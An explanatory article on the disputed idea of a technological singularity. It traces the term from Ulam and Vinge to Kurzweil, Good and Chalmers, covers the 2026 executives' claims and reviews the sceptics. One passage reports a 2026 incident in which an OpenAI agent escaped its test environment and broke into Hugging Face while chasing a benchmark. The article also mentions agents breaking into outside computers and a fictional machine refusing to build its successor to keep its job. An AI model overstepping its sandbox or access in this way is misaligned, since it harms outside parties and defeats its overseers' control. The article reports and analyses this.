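# Why experts dispute predictions of a technological singularity, and what is not known about the limits of machine intelligence

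## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast, or too strange, for people to foresee or control. In most versions of the prediction, engineers build an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves, which helps to build a better one, and eventually people can no longer follow what is being invented. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this can happen, and in 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said that it had started. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the word "singularity", whose meaning has shifted more than once since the 1950s.

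### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The word's use for a turning point in history goes back to a friend's recollection of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of computing. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam does not quote von Neumann or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, from August 2026, credits von Neumann with the idea of a point past which nobody can predict or control technology, but Ulam's sentence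 does not go that far.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983, he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His worry was partly professional, because a novelist could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

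Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller version in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He listed four routes to a greater-than-human mind: a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress would speed up once such minds drove it, and saw no reason why they should not make still better minds in still less time. He compared the change to the step from natural selection to human thought. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can test them through the survival of animals, and a machine that ran such tests even faster would bring a similar gain. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to concern ordinary progress.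 He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass readership and changed its meaning again. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the singularity as a future period, rather than a single moment, in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently transforms human life. A core feature is the merging of human and machine intelligence. His premise, as MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) summarises it, is that information technology grows exponentially and at a predictable rate, which let him predict a date of around 2045. Like Vinge, he compares the singularity to a black hole, but for the way it distorts whatever is falling towards it rather than the way it hides what is inside.

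### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on machine intelligence, sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's school of *accelerating change* holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have already seen. The strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

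Vinge's version is the *event horizon*. He argues that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that minds better than human ones would make a future different in kind. In the strong version of this argument, nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting what a superior mind would do requires being at least as clever. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

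The statistician I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argued for the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can help produce further technology that raises it again. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds far beyond the human level before it reaches any physical limit.

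The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the three strong claims tend to conflict. Kurzweil gives dated forecasts for a period that Vinge says nobody can foresee. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace the curve once machines do the research at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does not spell out the third conflict, between the horizon and the explosion, but "superintelligence will follow, and quickly" is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

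The horizon is the easiest of the strong claims to doubt. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win. A contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, collected by the economist Robin Hanson, argued similarly that simpler creatures get by around human beings by anticipating the few things about them that matter for survival, and that people might understand posthuman minds to the same limited degree. Vinge did not hold to the absolute version either, as his 1993 paper discusses what might come afterwards, including human extinction. These objections leave a weaker claim, that the details would be unpredictable.

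Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the schools of thought together into "Singularity paste", but Vinge's paper had already mixed them. In it, Vinge bases his predicted date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, describes an "opaque wall" across the future, and expects a runaway process in which minds build smarter minds.

### Terms, and four separate questions

*Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better AI systems, generation after generation. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement could happen without an explosion if each generation proved harder to build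 than the last.

In *exponential growth*, the doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, and is finite at every date. In *hyperbolic growth*, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years.

Hyperbolic growth contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, but exponential growth does not. An exponential curve also has no "knee" where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical, and the apparent bend moves when someone rescales the axes. This is a problem for Kurzweil's claim that humanity is near the knee of such a curve. The feeling of being at a turning point does not support the claim either, because people could have that feeling anywhere on the curve. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at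 the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on it, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat.

People who argue about the singularity also conflate four questions: whether machines can exceed human intelligence at all, by how much, how fast, and when. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separated some of these by defending two claims that a reader can accept or reject independently. The first is that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100. The second is that if it does arrive, an intelligence explosion will probably then produce vastly superhuman AI.

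Vinge conceded that a singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware performance would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

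*How fast* is independent of both. Machines could far surpass people over a century of ordinary research, with no explosion at any stage. As for *when*, someone can accept all the rest and not expect a singularity until 2200. The distinction matters when reading *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, published in July 2026 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He allows that superintelligence may come and could escape control, though he can sound as if he thinks the idea absurd. He denies that it is here, thinks it unlikely this decade, and doubts that later generations will ever single out one moment as the singularity.

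### The declarations of 2026

In May, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious of the year's announcements. *AI Radar #27*, by againstmoloch, quotes him as saying that people would look back and realise that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The remark places the singularity in the future, without giving a date, so it does not claim an arrival in any of the three senses. Marcus called it the "safer" thing to say.

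Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to TechCentral (2026), and he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive" for the world. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea of the singularity as a horizon beyond which the future can't be foreseen. As for an intelligence explosion, when Forbes asked whether the singularity had come, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied, "No, and nor does Altman". Russell noted that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. Altman's words best fit the least demanding sense, accelerating change, but Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, rejected even that. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," he said.

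Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. TechCentral presents the post as agreement with Altman, while The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* places a post by Musk a few weeks before Altman's remark, and Marcus traces the claim to January. Live Science reports that Musk cited as evidence AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. The mathematical results are relevant to how capable machines are, and so to whether and by how much they might exceed people, but they do not show machines building better machines or make the future harder to foresee.

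The break-ins concern loss of control, which journalists in 2026 often include in the definition of a singularity, though Yudkowsky's three schools do not treat it separately. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Marcus replied that a human had launched the exercise, and that OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented the attack. Jon Crowcroft, who teaches communications systems at Cambridge, blamed incompetent isolation of the test system. Their explanation is plausible, but control was still poor. As TechCentral points out, OpenAI took days to identify its own agent, and nobody intervened in the meantime. The agent was still pursuing a benchmark that people had set for it, and it built no successor. The episode is evidence of poor containment, which can happen with machines well below human level.

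Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok in October that "the singularity is here," according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He said the year had brought convincing evidence that it had begun, citing AI's gains in mathematics, physics and biology. He also cited a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those improvements allow better AI.

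This is the core claim of accelerating change, combined with the beginnings of an intelligence explosion. Clark's earlier statements show how much of that explosion he thinks is still to come. In May he put the odds of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In June he and a colleague, Marina Favaro, defined recursive self-improvement as a system designing and training its own successors. Anthropic stressed that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable, according to a Russian report in The Insider, *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*.

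Clark's lecture doesn't fit the horizon either. He cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up 43% from $30.77 trillion now. The figure assumes that the technology keeps improving, and Clark granted that it sounded outlandish, but he still attached a number to a date, as Kurzweil does and Vinge does not. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays Reuters, explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control. Yet according to *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Clark judged in the same lecture that people still had the technology under control. He may have contradicted himself, but more likely the reporters supplied that explanation and he meant the feedback loop.

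Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, was less dismissive than Russell or Marcus. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week quotes, that someone falling into a black hole can cross the event horizon and find that "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, the normality of daily life neither disproves Altman's claim nor supports it, since life would also seem normal if no singularity were near. Bostrom also said that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but cannot keep learning as it works, like a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

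Marcus noticed that none of the executives had defined the singularity, so he checked their announcements against one definition at a time. For Good's definition, he used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. A machine as good as the best humans should be able to do these tasks, which include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count, current systems could do two at most. This is one critic's count, and he has a stake in it, but his list provides a test that a machine could pass or fail, which the claim "we are in the singularity" lacks.

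Another test is whether AI drives the making of better AI. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African investor and technology writer, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, both use this test in TechCentral. Sidley thinks the process has begun, since "the next version of Claude will be designed and written by … Claude". The best evidence for his view is Anthropic's disclosure that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But making a successor also requires choices about architecture, training data and evaluation. Crowcroft would add that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Rosman would not say with confidence that the threshold has been crossed, and he doubted that anyone would recognise it at the time, because much of the evidence will be held by the companies making the claim.

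## The case that machines could far exceed human intelligence

Most arguments that machines will far surpass people go back to a few sentences that I. J. Good published in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 so that readers could inspect each premise, and in September 2026 a group of AI researchers, economists and philosophers applied it to today's AI companies. Kurzweil instead extrapolates from the history of technology, and critics have attacked his charts more than his logic.

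### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He drew his conclusion in the next sentence. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
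3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same, so there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good gave little support for the claim that people can build an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He did no calculation to support this, and the gap between the two machines is large, because his definition of ultraintelligence describes a superintelligence.

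If people designed the first machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine could design one better than itself. The best machine people can design is at least as good as the first one, and a better designer could improve on it. The machine might choose not to, however. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

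The argument does not establish an intelligence explosion, because it does not specify how much better each machine is than the last. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

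To rule out the second case, Good needs another premise, that each gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design the next machine. He never states this premise, and his definition doesn't guarantee it. Strictly, growth without limit requires slightly less, because gains that shrink slowly enough still add up. But if the first gain were 10%, the second a half of that, the third a third of it, and so on, a hundredfold increase would take more than ten billion billion generations, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

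Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but guessed well about the design, which he expected to be a very large artificial neural network that learns by reinforcement and has a strong command of language. The hidden premise remains untested because nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine.

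### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted opponents to have to say which premise they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

- *Equivalence:* there will be AI within centuries.
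- *Extension:* AI+ will follow AI within decades.
- *Amplification:* AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

Chalmers's published paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, though Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard him present the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define them. The paper also allows plenty of time for these systems to be developed. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it by about 2040.

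Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. *Situational* defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of resources. *Motivational* defeaters arise when people or machines do not want to build a successor, or when someone stops them. Chalmers did not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

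Chalmers based the equivalence premise mainly on *brain emulation*, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce human patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate it, and that a good enough simulation would behave intelligently. Some philosophers deny that any computer could do what a brain does. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since his argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer. John Searle and Ned Block object that a simulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because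 a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

Chalmers's other argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and the creatures who ask how it evolved would still all live on planets where it did. Its existence on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it evolved easily. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that such doubts made it best to base the premise mainly on emulation and give evolution a secondary role.

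That choice causes trouble for the extension premise, which depends on what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Emulation is not obviously such a method, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers answered that emulated brains on fast hardware would help researchers find an extendible method. In practice, the problem may not arise, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, another of the routes he listed, and developers have been extending that method for years. But he had used emulation to show that human-level AI is possible, and success so far does not prove that machine learning will reach that level.

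The amplification premise restates Good's argument, and Chalmers adds the premise that Good left out. This *proportionality thesis* holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and names three ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, as when each gain is half the previous one.

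In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observed that small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. He suggested that an average person's designs come to nothing of importance, while Alan Turing's led to the computer. The example shows that ability can matter a great deal, but Turing built on the work of other mathematicians, and he designed a machine that calculates rather than a mind better than his own. The thesis is about a series of designers, each more intelligent than the last, and nobody has a record of such a series.

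The argument therefore depends most on the amplification premise. Without it, equivalence and extension yield only a machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person. That would be momentous, but progress could level off soon afterwards. The 26 commentaries on the paper mostly concerned other things, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis. By his count, about fifteen favoured the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. One sceptic, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, came close to the central issue when he objected that ever smaller improvements can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case because they require each machine to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. The reply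 is fair as a point of logic, but it leaves open whether real machines would meet the definitions.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, whose existence many researchers dispute. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that rise with it. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability grows explosively. Whether science, diplomacy or happiness would also improve depends on how closely each is tied to programming, which Chalmers regarded as an open question. This version is easier to defend because it allows for programming ability to grow explosively while other abilities barely improve.

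Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was motivational, since people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build anything more intelligent. He also counted resource limits as defeaters, though he admitted that they could instead show that a system never had the capacity. His conclusion covers only a world without defeaters, so his argument could be sound even if a shortage of chips or electricity kept developers from ever building AI++, or superintelligence.

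### Why the human level need not be a maximum

The amplification premise would fail if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers found this hard to believe. He accepted that the laws of physics and computation may limit intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that human thought is close to those limits, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached them so recently.

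Human biology limits the brain in ways that have little to do with intelligence as such. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which restricts the size of the brain at birth. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb, and a body that had to find its food in the wild could not easily have supplied much more. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second in most conditions, while computer chips run through billions of cycles a second. Engineers can make a computer as large as a warehouse and supply it with millions of times as much electrical power as a brain uses.

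More hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, though. Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and wondered whether some whales might be ultraintelligent. Few people would conclude that they are, which suggests that organisation matters as well as size. The biological limits show that there is probably room above the human level, but not that people or machines can find a way to reach it. Chalmers considered the possibility that human minds sit on a local peak, where every small change would make them less intelligent. He thought this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can move to a very different design without going through all the intermediate ones.

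Speed is the most obvious advantage a machine could have. I. J. Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about half a minute and a century's in under an hour.

Good's figure compares the speed of individual pulses, and he did not claim that machines would think a million times faster. The brain makes up for slow pulses by running an enormous number of processes at once, so he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" too. Speed also does not improve the quality of thought, as Vinge's example of the accelerated dog shows. And the outside world would not speed up with the machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading AI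 model can take three months or more. For a researcher who thinks a million times faster than a person, three months would be like a wait of about 250,000 years.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than their speed. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate and can't be duplicated, whereas a developer can start another copy of a trained AI system whenever a computer is free to run it. Chan and colleagues estimated how many researchers this would amount to at OpenAI. They calculated that the company has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues treated that as a researcher's daily output. This gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200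 million if the estimate is off by about a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies currently employ.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If it cost a thousand times more, the company would still have 20,000 researchers. The paper also acknowledges that researchers can duplicate one another's efforts, and that even a very large number of mediocre ones may not replace one genius. Copies of a single system seem especially prone to duplicating work, since they would tend to have the same ideas. Copying could therefore provide a vast amount of intellectual labour without necessarily producing deeper insight.

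If machines also design computers, computer speed could grow at an accelerating rate. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a *speed explosion* in 1985. In Chalmers's version, computer speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once machines at the human level do that work, each doubling halves the time that the next one takes. Speed then grows hyperbolically, though physics prevents it from becoming infinite. Chalmers concluded more modestly that the process might push speed and intelligence towards their physical limits, whatever those are. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, but a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence were shrinking.

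### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) starts his argument with evolution rather than with a machine that designs its successor. In evolution, the more capable methods from one stage help to create the next, and he concludes that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process increases exponentially. He argues that technology continues the process that produced human beings, and that people now use each generation of technology to make the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, Kurzweil treats his law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with machines.

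Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) described plotting 49 famous computing devices from the past century on an exponential graph. Their power was already growing through the eras of electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, before Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil infers that when one technology reaches its limits, another will take over.

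Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out. World population and American oil production seemed to be growing exponentially before they slowed. In Modis's view, a quantity that has reached the "knee" Kurzweil describes will grow only about another hundredfold.

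Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he described the history of computing as a "cascade of S-curves", one for each technology. He and Modis disagree about whether the cascade itself ever flattens. Five successive technologies are evidence that one S-curve can follow another, but they don't guarantee a sixth. In 2021, Modis wrote that the accelerating trend predicted five milestones over the previous twenty years on the scale of the transistor, the internet or nuclear energy, and that he could find none. His count ended before ChatGPT, and someone else might have included smartphones or gene editing, so the result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a milestone.

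The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential trend is not a law of nature and that an exponential curve has no "knee" where growth suddenly takes off. Neither objection shows that growth will stop. Hofstadter has since moved a long way towards expecting dramatic change soon, partly because of ChatGPT, but both objections still hold.

Kevin Kelly, a writer and editor on technology, found a different fault in Kurzweil's best-known chart. The chart plots major events from the origin of life to the computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The events fall roughly on a straight line, with shorter gaps between events closer to the present. Kelly argued that the line on a chart built this way always leads to "now", whatever date its maker chooses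 as the present.

People remember recent history in more detail than ancient history, so suppose someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who chose events the same way in 1800 would have got the same line, pointing to 1800.

The biologist PZ Myers similarly charged that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied by plotting lists of important events from 15 independent sources, which also fell on a straight line. This is a good answer to Myers, since it makes it unlikely that Kurzweil chose events to fit his theory. But it doesn't answer Kelly, because the compilers of all 15 lists were looking back from roughly the same present and could all have given more space to recent events. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher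 sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, has warned that memory could make events appear to accelerate in this way.

Kelly's objection does not apply to the computing data, because anyone can measure the price and performance of a machine from 1901 without deciding how important it was. But the data show cheaper calculation, not greater intelligence. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck for AI was software rather than hardware, so he did not regard hardware trends as a good guide. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly criticized Kurzweil's plan to reach machine intelligence by studying the brain, arguing that data about the brain may accumulate exponentially while insight into how it works grows only linearly. Kurzweil's law is thus well supported for the cost of computing but weak as a general law of history, and it does not by itself show that cheaper computing will lead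 to a superhuman mind.

### The claim in 2026

Chan and colleagues return to Good's feedback loop. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI led the paper with Christoph Winter and Sören Mindermann of CASP. In all, 22 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek, who works at the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

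Some of these authors work for companies that stand to gain if investors believe that AI will soon improve itself. But the paper warns that people could lose control of superhuman systems, and proposes that governments consider compulsory reporting, outside auditors and limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period.

The central claim is that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

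They claim much less than Good did. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, while they write that one "could" happen and call the evidence preliminary. Their machine needs to be good only at AI research, whereas Good's surpasses people at everything from the outset. Their starting point is therefore far easier to reach, but it is less certain that other abilities will follow. They allow that AI might become superhuman in some fields long before others, and that even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

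Chan and colleagues differ most from Good in how they treat his hidden premise. They turn it into a number that researchers can try to measure, the returns to research (r), which is how many times AI software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Under full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Good did not see that his argument needed such a number. Chan and colleagues also state that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. This would end any explosion, but they do not know how far it would go first.

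Clark signed this paper the month before he told the meetings in Bangkok that the singularity was here. In it, he and his co-authors judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems were probably approaching it.

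## The case that the singularity is ridiculous

Many scientists doubt the singularity, and a few treat it as a joke. The best-known dismissals are a few sentences long and contain more scorn than reasoning. Other sceptics have argued at length, often naming something machines would not be able to do, so their arguments can now be checked against the evidence available in 2026.

### Two famous dismissals

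Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there is "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He compared it to futuristic fantasies from his childhood, such as domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars, and added that processing power is not "pixie dust". The comparison is mostly ridicule, because comparing the singularity to predictions that came true, such as Moon landings and video calls, would make it look sensible. Some of the things on Pinker's list also failed for lack of customers, not because engineers could not build them, and AI has plenty of customers and investors.

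Pinker did give two arguments. The first was that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it will happen. That is true, but Good and Chalmers gave premises for their conclusion and did not just imagine it. The second was that faster processing does not by itself produce intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, quotes this point with approval in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), but he also credits larger networks and data sets, which need more processing power, with most of the recent progress in recognising speech and images. That progress has continued, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working soon. Processing power still needs a good learning method, but it has achieved far more than Pinker's remark suggests.

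In 2017, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity "preposterous" and said that it distracts people from more pressing problems. He expected people to become heavily dependent on AI tools and to give them more authority than they warrant. Calling the singularity preposterous gives no reason to doubt that it will happen. His other points are about priorities and don't settle that question either, because a distant danger can be both real and a distraction. His warning about authority has held up well, and the Hugging Face break-in is one example.

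### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, that a singularity would require much more intelligent software, not just faster hardware. Faster hardware only runs existing programs more quickly. To write the more intelligent software, people would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition. But the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, which slows them down. Allen and Greaves called this the *complexity brake*. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected people at the end of this century to still be wondering whether it was near.

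Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software improves quickly too. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain cannot be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies its design compresses to about 50 million bytes and the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry many times.

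The production-planning example is impressive, but it is a single problem. The argument from the genome is weaker because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. A genome also cannot build a brain without a living cell and a growing body, as PZ Myers objected when Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2010.

Engineers built today's leading AI systems without first working out how people think, which was the step that the two sides were arguing about. They trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and they do not fully understand the results either. The premise that intelligent software has to wait for a science of the mind therefore no longer holds. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well, and it may also apply to AI research itself if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

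### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of a freestanding, general intelligence in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, and inferred that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. For example, a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably die within a few days because it lacks the octopus's instincts. Chollet also noted that most people with extraordinarily high IQs do not achieve extraordinary things, and concluded that a better brain makes little difference without better circumstances. In his view, most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions.

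Yudkowsky replied the following month that the theorem covers every logically possible world, most of which are random noise in which nobody could learn anything. The real world is full of regularities, so a good learner can do well at many tasks. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, who had no use for rocket engineering, yet people with those brains reached the Moon. Circumstances matter, but a chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by books and conversation, does not learn algebra.

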